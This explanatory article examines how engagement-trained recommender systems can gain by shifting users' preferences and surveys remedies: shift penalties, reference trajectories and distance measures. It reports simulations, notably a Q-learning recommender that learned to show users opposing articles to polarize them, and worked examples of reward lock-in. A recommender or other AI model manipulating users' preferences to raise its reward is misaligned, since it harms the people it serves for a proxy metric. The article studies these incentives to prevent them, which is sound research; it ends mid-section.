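# Penalties and constraints against recommender-induced preference shift

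## Why a recommender can gain by changing what users like

A recommender system is software that selects the few videos, songs, articles or posts a person will see from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Companies commonly train these systems to maximize engagement, measured by clicks, likes or viewing time. But what people see also affects what they come to like, so a recommender that serves the same person many times can increase engagement either by finding content that suits the person better or by changing the person's preferences to fit the available content. Researchers have proposed several ways to alter training so that the system no longer gains by changing preferences. These include subtracting a penalty for preference shift from the engagement reward, limiting how far simulated preferences may move, and scoring recommendations with preferences that the system did not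 shape. Most of the direct tests date from 2022 and used simulated users.

### The recommendation loop

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model recommendation as a loop. At each step, the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list or mix of items, and the user picks one. The policy is the rule that determines the next slate from the history of slates and choices. The user's choice at step t depends on their preferences, written uₜ, a vector (list of numbers) that gives how much they value each kind of item. The slate also affects the user's preferences at step t + 1. Any change in preferences caused by the recommender's choices is an induced preference shift. The system records slates and choices but cannot observe uₜ directly.

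An item is a vector too, written xₜ, with one number for each kind of content. Engagement is the inner product of the two vectors, which one gets by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results:

rₜ = uₜ · xₜ

If a user's preferences are 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for football, a video purely about cooking scores 0.8 and one purely about football scores 0.6. A video that mixes the two in the user's proportions scores (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.6) = 1. The score is a modelling device, since a real platform has only proxies for it, such as clicks.

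If preferences and items are vectors with two coordinates, all scaled to length one, each is a point on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's preferences and the item. Engagement is 1 when the two point the same way, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A recommender does not always gain by changing a user's preferences. In the circle example, suppose the catalogue holds an item in every direction and each user always gets the one that fits. Every user then yields a reward of 1 at every step, so moving their preferences gains nothing. The recommender can gain only if some users would yield more reward than others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why this might happen. A platform may stock more content for some preferences than for others, and people with strong preferences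 may engage more than people with weak ones. Predictability is a third reason, since a user who reliably picks the best match from a mixed slate yields more than one who picks half at random. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was referring to predictability when he said that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable" (quoted in Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*).

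### What a longer horizon adds

Over many steps, the recommender maximizes the sum of uₜ · xₜ. Each term measures how well an item matches the user's preferences at that step. No term compares those preferences with the ones the user started with, so the sum does not penalize the shift itself. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

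Whether training finds and uses this gap depends a good deal on how far ahead it counts rewards. Myopic training counts only the immediate reward. Long-horizon training counts rewards over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and adjusts the policy toward those that lead to more total reward.

An invented example over ten steps shows the difference. The best items available for a user lie 60 degrees from their preferences, so the recommender gets a reward of 0.5 per step if it leaves those preferences unchanged. Another kind of item lies about 78 degrees away and gives a reward of only 0.2, but showing it for three steps moves the user to a part of the circle where the catalogue has many items. The recommender can then offer items within about 26 degrees of the user's preferences, for a reward of 0.9 per step.

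| Steps completed | Total if the user is left alone | Total if the user is shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.2 at the first step and leaves the user's preferences alone. A system that counts all ten steps does better by shifting them, and has made up the early loss by the sixth step. Many systems fall between these extremes because training often discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, training is myopic. With the figures above, shifting becomes the better plan once γ passes roughly 0.78.

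### The user tampering argument

The example assumes that a way of shifting the user exists. Carey and colleagues ask when the structure of a decision problem allows such a gain. They say there is a control incentive on a variable when, under every optimal policy, there is some situation in which a different decision, acting only through that variable, would change the expected reward. The incentive is a property of the problem and its objective, so it doesn't require the software to have intentions. For a system that selects social media posts to maximize clicks, a control incentive on the user's opinions can arise if the posts influence opinions and the opinions influence later clicks. A causal diagram shows this as an unbroken path from post to opinion to click. The path establishes only that an incentive is possible. Whether one exists in a particular case, and how large it is, depends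 on the probabilities and rewards involved.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this kind of reasoning to media platforms. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have just opened accounts. Each has been shown the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all of them, so their records are identical. But Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. Since past clicks cannot fully explain future ones, a proper model must include the user's hidden interests. Reading can change those interests, so the model also needs an arrow from recommendations to interests, which gives the path that Carey and colleagues describe.

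Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when a recommender can influence users' hidden interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. A trained system "exploits" tampering when, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable but not exploited, because training may never produce a system that does it.

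They also argue that tampering with users differs from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that scores it. A recommender that tampers with users changes part of its environment, while its scoring function still gives a click the same value. Several known remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity does not affect what the system observes next. A recommender cannot meet that assumption, because it learns from clicks, which reflect users' interests. Rewarding the system for the engagement that a separate model of the user's preferences would predict could still work in principle. But someone would have to build that model and keep it up to date as people's interests change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

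Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether an ordinary algorithm would exploit tampering. The recommender makes 30 successive recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user is represented by three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance of clicking each of the others. Whenever users are shown an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click their own side's articles, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They used its simple tabular form because, unlike the neural-network version, it provably converges to the best policy.

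With left-wing users, the trained system went through three phases. For about the first quarter of the sequence, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The trade-off is similar to the one in the ten-step example. Showing the strong left user an opposing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, but each of the roughly fifteen recommendations in the second half can gain up to 0.35. The simulation did not make centrist users susceptible to this shift, and the system recommended what they already liked. The same phases appeared with simulated users the algorithm had not encountered in training.

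It is less clear how much reward the tampering added. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept converging on the manipulative policy even though a safer one would have done nearly as well. The result could equally suggest that manipulation added little reward in this environment. Both readings are somewhat uncertain, because about a third of the random recommendations would also have come from the opposing side, so the comparison policy polarized its users somewhat by accident. The simulation also assumed the polarizing effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from research on exposure to opposing views on social media, simplified it heavily, and call the whole environment highly abstracted.

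People may also resist being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. In this model, which is also theoretical, the platform earns from consumption and does better when users are passive. To the extent that real users resist in this way, recommended content changes their opinions less, and the platform can gain less from changing them.

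### Why myopic training is no full remedy

Myopic training, which ignores future rewards, removes the recommender's incentive to accept a loss now for a more profitable user later, but the recommendations can still change what users like.

Suppose a recommender shows whatever fits a user's tastes best at the moment, and watching a kind of video makes people like it slightly more. A user with a mild taste for short comic clips is shown them and comes to like them more, so they fit even better at the next step. The user's tastes drift steadily in one direction, even though nothing in the training rewarded the drift. This mechanism requires no planning by the recommender. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a system that optimizes for immediate enjoyment may show more and more short, fast, stimulating material, which may in time shorten attention spans and turn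 people away from longer work. That example is a conjecture with no data behind it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) classes a system's influence as goal-directed if the system would have adapted its behaviour had its actions influenced the world differently, and as incidental otherwise. For most trained systems, one has to apply this test to the training process, because the finished policy is frozen. In the ten-step example, the influence is goal-directed under long-horizon training, which would not have produced the early recommendations that sacrificed immediate reward if they had not changed the user's preferences. Myopic training would have produced the same first recommendation either way.

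Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for exploitation that is similar to this one but covers somewhat more cases. A myopic recommender that has learned to follow a user's changing tastes will sometimes recommend differently from one trained where tastes are fixed, because the same click history then implies different current preferences. Read literally, their definition would count this as exploiting user tampering, even though the recommender is only following changes in the user's tastes.

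The difference between long-horizon and myopic training may not matter much to the user. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, long-horizon training earned more engagement than myopic training, 7.49 against 5.71, and drove users' preferences strongly toward one region. The myopic policy moved them toward the same region, but less strongly. A company that wants to avoid shifting preferences, and not just remove the incentive to shift them, therefore has to examine the shift itself, whichever way it trained the system.

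### Whether deployed systems gain this way

All of this describes what could happen. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They chose their simulated setting so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they note that real settings may not all have this property.

Reports on real long-horizon recommenders show gains but mostly leave their source open. Carroll and colleagues mention reinforcement learning work led by YouTube, Meta and others that significantly increased performance in real use, but they do not break the increases down by cause. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares a system trained on the total reward of a whole session with systems trained to predict individual actions. The session-trained system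 scored best on every off-policy measure, meaning every estimate from logged data of how a policy would have performed if deployed. However, the estimators did not agree well on scale, and a higher estimated return per session could come from better matching or from changes in what users like.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes recommenders at Spotify designed to increase listening over months, on the hypothesis that recommendations help by fostering "item-level listening habits". One model predicts whether a user will briefly engage with an item, and another, called a "stickiness model", forecasts how strong a habit the user will form with it. The design therefore counts a lasting change in behaviour as part of the benefit. That change doesn't establish that preferences changed, because someone who starts listening to a podcast every week may have acquired a taste for it or may have found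 a programme they would have liked all along.

The best field evidence favours the second explanation, at least in one case. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which a large short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep for the treated users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they wanted it. On this account, the campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender adjusted to tastes that users already had.

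Preferences are unobserved here too, so the experiment cannot rule out that some viewers learned to like celebrity videos by watching them. But it does show how little one can infer from engagement alone, since a sustained rise after new exposure could occur whether the recommender discovered a taste or created one. To distinguish the two, a platform could randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a myopic policy for some months, then show both groups the same slates and compare their choices.

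## Subtracting a penalty for preference shift from the reward

A long-horizon recommender's objective has no term for preference shift, so the most direct remedy is to add one. The designer chooses a trajectory of preferences to treat as acceptable, estimates how far a policy moves users away from it, and subtracts from the engagement reward a penalty based on that distance. The designer then trains the recommender to maximize the penalized reward.

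### The general objective

In its simplest form, the score of a policy is

J = R − νD

R is total engagement, averaged over the randomness in what the recommender shows and what users pick. D is the distance between the preferences users develop under the policy and the reference trajectory, the course of preferences the designer treats as acceptable. The penalty weight ν (nu) is the amount of engagement subtracted for each unit of distance. At ν = 0, the objective is ordinary engagement. At ν = 0.5, a policy with a distance of four units must produce more than two extra units of engagement to score higher than a policy with a distance of zero.

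The reference trajectory may be the user's initial preferences, held constant, or the preferences the user would have developed under some other recommender. Either way, the designer must estimate the preferences with a user model fitted to the platform's records.

Carroll and colleagues compare the approach to work on side effects in reinforcement learning, where the designer penalizes changes that the reward function ignores, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The designer measures these changes against a baseline state of the world, which corresponds to the reference trajectory. A robot usually gains very little by breaking a vase, so a small penalty will prevent it. But a recommender's extra engagement may come from shifting users' preferences, and then the penalty has to exceed the gain.

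*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an extended abstract that preceded the 2022 paper, framed the idea around a "safe policy", a recommender whose influence on users the designer trusts. In the 2022 version, the designer instead trusts certain ways preferences might develop over time. The reference therefore need not come from a recommender, and could be preferences that never change. The claim also became slightly weaker. In the 2021 abstract, recommenders trained this way "avoid manipulative behaviors", while in the 2022 abstract Carroll and colleagues write that they "can avoid" them. Both versions use the term "trust region", which suggests a boundary, but the penalty in the 2022 paper sets none, so a policy may shift users' preferences by any amount if the extra engagement offsets the penalty.

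### From two penalties to a weighted sum

Carroll and colleagues penalize distance from two references at once. One is the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other is the natural preference shift, the course preferences would take under a recommender that picks content at random. With a separate weight for each, the objective is

R − ν₁D₀ − ν₂Dₙ

Their distance is the total engagement score of the items the user picked under the policy, measured by the user's current preferences, minus the total for the same items measured by the reference preferences. A forum post, *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, gives the example of a cooking AI that could convince a person to order toast so that it never has to bake cake again. The toast scores well by the person's new tastes and badly by the old ones, so the distance is large.

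Let R₀ be the engagement that the chosen items would have earned under the initial preferences, and Rₙ what they would have earned under the naturally shifted ones. Then D₀ = R − R₀ and Dₙ = R − Rₙ. Substituting these into the objective gives

R − ν₁(R − R₀) − ν₂(R − Rₙ)

= R − ν₁R + ν₁R₀ − ν₂R + ν₂Rₙ

= (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)R + ν₁R₀ + ν₂Rₙ

The penalized objective is a weighted sum of three engagement scores for the same items. Carroll and colleagues state, without a derivation, that it reduces to R + ν₁′R₀ + ν₂′Rₙ. Dividing the sum by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ sets the weight on R to 1 and gives the other weights as ν₁′ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂). This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ is positive.

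The three terms had equal weight in the experiments, so ν₁′ = ν₂′ = 1. This requires ν₁ and ν₂ each to equal 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, so ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. As a penalty, equal weighting therefore subtracts a third of a unit of engagement for each unit of distance from each reference.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance to the reward, while the formula in the same appendix subtracts it. The plus sign is almost certainly a mistake, because with one reference and an unweighted distance, the pseudocode would give 2R − R₀, which rewards the recommender for shifting preferences.

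Because engagement is an inner product, the three scores can also be combined into a single reward at each step, which is the match between the item and a blend of the three preference vectors. With equal weights, the blend is their average. Suppose a user started at 0 degrees on the circle and would naturally have drifted to 60 degrees, but the recommender has moved them to 120 degrees. An item at 120 degrees matches the user's current preferences perfectly, but its average score is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3, or about 0.33. An item at 60 degrees is the best choice, with an average score of (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67.

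A myopic recommender takes the blend as given, since its next slate affects only later preferences, so the penalty simply changes which items fit best. A long-horizon recommender can still gain by moving the blend toward items that are easy to supply. But it can move only the current preferences, which make up one third of the blend under equal weights, because what it shows affects neither the initial preferences nor the natural shift. The penalty therefore weakens the incentive to shift preferences without removing it, and the two fixed parts counteract that incentive whenever the new items suit the reference preferences badly.

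### How large a weight is enough

In the ten-step example, the recommender earns a total reward of 5.0 if it leaves the user alone and 6.9 if it shifts the user's preferences. With the initial preferences as the only reference, leaving the user alone gives a distance of zero, because the preferences never change and R and R₀ are both 5.0. If R₀ is −4.0 for the shifting policy, the distance is 6.9 − (−4.0) = 10.9. The first three items contribute 0.2 each to this R₀, so the other seven average about −0.66, which places them roughly 131 degrees from the user's initial preferences.

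The shifting policy therefore scores 6.9 − 10.9ν, while leaving the user alone scores 5.0 for any ν. The two scores are equal when ν = 1.9 / 10.9, or about 0.17.

| Penalty weight | Score for leaving the user alone | Score for shifting the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.90 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.81 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 4.72 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 |

The break-even weight is the extra engagement divided by the extra distance, so it is higher for milder shifts that produce the same extra engagement. If the items shown to the shifted user had a value of 3.0 under the initial preferences, the distance would be 3.9 and the break-even weight about 0.49. A weight of 0.3 would allow this shift but prevent the drastic one.

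The break-even weight also depends on how long the interaction lasts. The shifting policy loses 0.3 on each of the first three steps and gains 0.4 on each later one. Over twenty steps, its lead in engagement grows to 5.9 and the distance grows to about 26.5, so the break-even weight is 0.22. This weight approaches 0.26 as the interaction gets longer. A weight of 0.2 would prevent the shift in a ten-step simulation but permit it over twenty steps. Carroll and colleagues trained their user models on simulated interactions ten steps long, and people use real platforms for far longer, so a weight that worked in the simulation might well be too small in deployment.

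With both references and equal weights, the policies can be compared by the sum of their three scores, ignoring the factor of a third. The shifting policy gets 6.9 − 4.0 = 2.9 plus its Rₙ, and leaving the user alone gets 10.0 plus its own Rₙ. Shifting scores higher only if its items earn over 7.1 more than the alternative's under the naturally shifted preferences, summed over the ten steps. That could happen if the user would have drifted toward those items anyway, in which case the recommender would have changed the user's preferences rather little.

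### When the weights reach 1

A weight can also be too large. When ν₁ + ν₂ = 1, the coefficient of R is zero, so the recommender earns the same reward for an item whether or not the user likes it now. Current preferences still matter indirectly, because they help determine which item the user picks from a slate.

When ν exceeds 1, the coefficient of R is negative, so satisfying the user's current preferences lowers the policy's score. With the initial preferences again as the only reference and ν = 1.5, the objective is −0.5R + 1.5R₀. An item that exactly matches the user's initial tastes scores −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 if those tastes have not changed. If they have moved 60 degrees away, the item matches the user's current tastes at only 0.5, and its score rises to −0.25 + 1.5 = 1.25. An excessive penalty therefore creates a new incentive to shift users' preferences away from the content they are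 shown.

Fixing the weight on R at 1 avoids this, because any non-negative ν₁′ and ν₂′ correspond to penalty weights that add up to less than 1. A designer who sets ν₁ and ν₂ directly has to check that their sum is less than 1.

Both limits arise because this distance is a difference in engagement, so R appears in the penalty as well as the reward. If D were the angle between the two preference vectors, for example, the coefficient of R would stay at 1 no matter how large the weight was. A very large weight would then make the recommender keep preferences near the reference even if doing so greatly reduced engagement, but it would not reward the recommender for showing people things they dislike.

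### The weighted sum as a hedge

Carroll and colleagues defend the weighted sum as a way of "hedging our bets" about how good or bad preference shifts are. They treat the three scores as rival definitions of value, each with a known fault. Current engagement ignores the shift. Training a recommender only to stay close to the initial preferences would reward it for preventing change, although people's tastes routinely change by themselves. The natural shift is only an approximation, because it uses a random recommender to stand in for a user who has access to all content. They therefore think it would also be wrong simply to reproduce that recommender's effects. A policy that does fairly well on all three scores is less affected by an error in any one of them.

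Treating the weights as probabilities is one way to make the argument precise. If the designer thinks the three definitions are equally likely to be correct, and a unit of value means the same under each, then the average of R, R₀ and Rₙ is the expected value of the policy. A total penalty weight above 1 would then make no sense, because it would give current preferences a negative probability. The assumption of a common unit is questionable, though, because satisfying a taste that someone gave up years ago may be worth less to them than satisfying an equally strong current one.

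An average also lets a very good result under one definition make up for poor results under the others. A policy with scores of 9, 0 and 0 beats one with scores of 3, 3 and 2.9, even though the second does better under two of the three definitions. A designer who mainly wants to avoid the worst case could maximize the lowest of the three scores instead, and would then choose the second policy.

A more serious objection is that the weights have no independent justification. Carroll and colleagues call them hyperparameters, settings the designer fixes before training, and do not argue for equal weights over any others. Their simulation cannot justify the weights either, because they compare the trained policies using the unweighted sum of the three scores as their best proxy for true value. A policy trained to maximize that sum should do well on it whether or not the weights are right. The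 choice of weights matters because, in the ten-step example, the shifting policy stays ahead with a weight of 0.1 but not with a weight of 0.2.

The paper's best answer is that ordinary engagement training also has these penalty weights, set to zero. The weighted sum is partly meant to make explicit that the penalty should not be zero. This is a good argument for having some penalty, but not for choosing a weight of one third over any other positive weight.

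Users' judgements about particular shifts could narrow the range of weights. The weight has to be above the break-even value of any shift they reject and below that of any shift they welcome. If they reject the drastic shift in the ten-step example and welcome the milder one, any weight between 0.17 and 0.49 would work. But if they welcome the drastic shift, perhaps because it introduced them to a lasting interest, and reject the milder one, no weight would fit both judgements. The designer would then have to change the reference trajectory or the distance measure. Users' judgements might also depend on whether they are asked before or after the shift.

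*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that this difficulty is not limited to recommenders. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning, to cases where a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. The same event can then have different values under different reward functions, just as one item contributes differently to R, R₀ and Rₙ. The paper compares eight notions of alignment and concludes that all of them may either fail to avoid undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. Adjusting the penalty weight trades off much the same two faults, because profitable shifts go ahead if it is too low, and the recommender also avoids harmless shifts that the designer did not think to include in the reference if it is too high. Carroll and colleagues accept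 that any list of safe shifts is likely to leave some out.

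## Choosing the trajectory from which shift is measured

The penalty weight sets the size of the penalty for each unit of preference shift, and the reference trajectory determines what counts as shift. Carroll and colleagues use two references, the user's initial preferences and the natural preference shift. When a user's tastes would have changed anyway, these references can push the recommender in opposite directions.

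### How a reference can create an incentive to interfere

Suppose a user starts at 0 degrees on the circle and would drift to 60 degrees for reasons unrelated to the recommender. The catalogue has an item in every direction. Under ordinary engagement training, the recommender gets a reward of 1 per step whether the user drifts or stays, so it gains nothing by interfering with the drift.

With a penalty of weight one third for distance from the initial preferences, the recommender scores each item against a blend of two thirds current preferences and one third initial preferences. If the user stays at 0 degrees, the two coincide and the best item still scores 1. If the user drifts to 60 degrees, no item matches both, and the best one, at about 41 degrees, scores 0.88. The recommender gains 0.12 per step if it can keep the user at 0 degrees instead, perhaps by withholding content that would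 feed the new interest. The penalty has created an incentive to influence the user that ordinary training lacked in this case.

The figures reverse when the natural preference shift is the reference. This reference moves to 60 degrees along with the user, so the recommender scores lower if it prevents the change. The table gives the best score per step for three possible outcomes. Each reference has a weight of one third.

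| Where the user's preferences end up | Initial preferences as reference | Natural shift as reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 30 degrees | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 60 degrees | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With both references, the recommender does best if the user's preferences change half as much as they would have without interference. Combining the references removes the incentive to prevent any change, but leaves an incentive to slow it.

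### Why the natural shift uses random slates

Natural preference shift is ideally defined by an "omniscient" user, who can access and process all content and so controls how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a user. Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who receives random slates, because a random recommender cannot steer what the user believes is available.

Simulated users tend to adopt preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy, while trying to stay somewhat consistent with their current ones. They form this expectation by cubing the proportion of each kind of content in the current slate and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A slate with 60 percent cooking and 40 percent football therefore leads them to expect about 77 percent cooking. An evenly divided slate leads them to expect an even division, so the random recommender does not make any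 kind of content seem scarcer than it is.

The simulation also makes the random recommender look closer to the ideal than it would be on a real platform. Each simulated slate is a mixture of all kinds of content, and the random recommender offers the same even mixture at every step. A real slate might hold ten items. If one item in a thousand suits a user with an unusual taste, a random recommender would show that user a suitable item about once in a hundred slates, while an omniscient user would find one immediately. The taste might never develop under the random recommender, and a system that strengthened it by helping the user find such items would then be penalized.

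Carroll and colleagues also describe random slates as an approximation to having no recommender. Without a recommender, however, people might search, ask friends or spend their time on something else. The simulated user has to pick an item from every slate, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and so cannot leave a dull random feed.

Random exposure can also change preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, simulated users who become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations caused some drift. If a platform draws random slates from a catalogue of mostly football videos, the reference will include whatever effect seeing so much football has on people.

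In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users under the random recommender kept fairly varied preferences but drifted toward one region, while both unpenalized policies moved them toward the opposite one. By the engagement-based distance, the long-horizon policy was 7.57 units from the initial preferences and 8.58 from the natural shift. The myopic policy was about 3.7 units from each. The long-horizon policy was therefore the worse of the two by either reference, although the references imply different views of where users ought to end up.

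### Three baselines and what they require

Farquhar and colleagues propose three references, which they call baselines, for a related method that scores recommendations using preferences that the system's own actions did not affect.

| Baseline | Source of the reference preferences | What the designer needs | Version in their recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A default policy that the designer trusts | A simulation of the whole system, good enough to infer how the user would have developed under that policy | A policy that picks articles uniformly at random |
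| State baseline | An assumed rule for how preferences develop | Knowledge of how preferences tend to develop | Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more preferred at every step |
| Fixed state | Preferences at one moment, held constant | A record of those preferences, and reason to expect little change | The preferences at the start of training |

The natural preference shift is a policy baseline whose default recommender is random, and the initial preferences are a fixed state. Designers who cannot simulate a default recommender but think they know how tastes usually change can also use the state baseline.

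Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. It is also the most demanding, because the designer must predict how a user would have developed under a policy the user may never have encountered. A platform could check such predictions by giving the default policy to a random group of users. That would show how the group developed on average, but the designer would still need a model to predict how a particular user outside the group would have developed. If the default policy recommended items at random, the platform would also have to accept lower engagement from the group. A chronological feed might be a more tolerable default, though it favours whoever posts most.

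The state baseline requires less simulation, but any error in the assumed rule becomes part of what the designer treats as natural. The rule in the table steadily narrows users' tastes. A recommender that narrowed tastes at the same rate would match this baseline exactly, even if users would have kept broad tastes without the recommender.

A fixed state is the simplest choice, although even that has to be estimated. In the simulation, all three baselines reduced drift by similar amounts, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others.

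Farquhar and colleagues set two conditions for any baseline. It must not depend on anything the recommender's current action affects, because otherwise the recommender could gain by moving the baseline. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because otherwise the training algorithm would lose its usual convergence guarantees. A baseline based on what users typically come to like under the current recommender would fail the second condition if the designer kept updating that baseline during training.

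### Users whom earlier systems have already shifted

A designer also has to decide when the reference trajectory starts. Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier recommenders may already have pushed existing users' preferences to extremes. If the trajectory is predicted forward from today, the measured shift will not include any earlier change.

Suppose a user joined a platform at 0 degrees and an earlier recommender moved them to 90 degrees. If the designer takes today's preferences as the initial ones, a new policy that keeps the user at 90 degrees has a distance of zero, while a policy under which the user returns to 0 degrees is penalized. The designer has in effect accepted the earlier shift. A natural-shift reference that starts today avoids this problem only to the extent that the user would drift back toward 0 degrees under random slates.

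Carroll and colleagues propose estimating a user's preferences before their first interaction with the platform and simulating the reference from there. But other platforms may have already shaped a new user's preferences. And someone who joined at 15 and is now 25 has changed for many reasons, so using a fixed reference from ten years ago would penalize the recommender for serving an adult's tastes.

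An example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows how much the starting point can matter. At each step, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state by the next step. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to inaction and −100 to being shown the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to inaction.

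Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts ten steps. If the system scores each step by his current preferences, always showing him the theories earns −100 once and then 100 nine times, for a total of 800. Doing nothing earns only 100, so the system converts him. If the system scores every step by his initial preferences, always showing him the theories earns −1,000 and doing nothing still earns 100, so it doesn't convert him. The natural-shift objective gives the same totals as his initial preferences, because Bob would have stayed in his natural state if the system had done nothing, so it also protects him from conversion.

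Now suppose an earlier system has already made Bob a conspiracy theorist. The same reward values give these totals over ten steps:

| Plan | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the theories | 1,000 | −800 |
| Never show them | −1,000 | −10 |
| Show them once, then stop | −800 | 190 |

Bob's initial preferences are now those of a conspiracy theorist, so the system keeps showing him the theories. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". If Bob lost interest by chance, the best policy would be to draw him back in. Periodically asking him for new preferences may not help, because he would ask for more of the same. The natural-shift objective uses a conspiracy theorist's preferences to score only the first step. It uses Bob's natural preferences to score the other nine, because inaction would have returned him to his natural state by then. The best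 plan is therefore to stop showing him the theories after one step.

That recovery depends on computing the reference only once, at the start. If the designer recomputes it at every step from Bob's current preferences, the first step of each new plan is again scored using a conspiracy theorist's preferences. The system shows him conspiracy theories now and plans to stop at the next step, but when that step comes, it makes the same plan again. The paper's analysis of systems that replan in this way confirms that a system optimizing the natural-shift objective never stops showing him the theories.

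Recomputing the reference can also hide a gradual shift. Suppose a recommender shifts a user's preferences by 5 degrees in each of twelve steps and always shows the item that fits perfectly. Measured from the initial preferences, the total distance is about 2.33. If the designer resets the reference to the user's latest preferences before each step, the total is about 0.05, although the preferences have shifted 60 degrees in both cases.

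Recomputing the reference is still useful because one that starts only once can drift far from the actual user, for example after a house move that gives them an interest in gardening. Farquhar and colleagues define their baselines from the state at the time of each decision. They say an earlier method works badly over many steps because its comparison users diverge from the real ones. A designer could keep the original reference in the penalty and use current preferences only to predict what the user will choose, but would then need another way to add outside events to the reference.

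### Harms and benefits that both references miss

A reference can fail to reflect harm to the user even when its starting point is well chosen. In a second example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a recommender can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and values them less. The best policy under both the initial-reward and natural-shift objectives is still to show clickbait every time. Both objectives leave out the loss of trust because they score each item with the preferences of someone who has never become disillusioned.

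These objectives use only the reference preferences. Carroll and colleagues' weighted sum also includes engagement under current preferences, which would fall as the user became disillusioned. With enough weight on that term, the recommender would stop showing clickbait. This is a reason to keep current preferences in the objective even though the recommender can influence them.

The clickbait example also depends on what the designer counts as doing nothing. The paper treats showing news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default, though it calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the designer had chosen a default that showed clickbait, the reference would have been a disillusioned user.

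Measuring from the natural shift can also rule out influence that people might welcome. In a third example, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge while tired, but once energized she wants the nudges to continue. The rewards and the ways her preferences change are identical to Bob's, so the best policy under the natural-shift objective is again to do nothing. A designer who wants the system to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana would need a different reference for each of them, and could not tell the two cases apart from their mathematical structure.

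## Measuring the distance between preferences

After choosing a reference, the designer must decide how to measure the distance between a user's preferences and that reference. The measure affects which shifts the penalty discourages, because a shift that is large by one measure can be zero by another.

### The engagement difference

With vₜ for the reference preferences, the engagement difference that Carroll and colleagues penalize is, at one step,

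dₜ = uₜ · xₜ − vₜ · xₜ

The measure therefore needs the chosen item as well as the two preference vectors.

Suppose a user would have stayed at 130 degrees on the circle, but a recommender has moved them 140 degrees, to 270. The difference depends on which item the user then picks.

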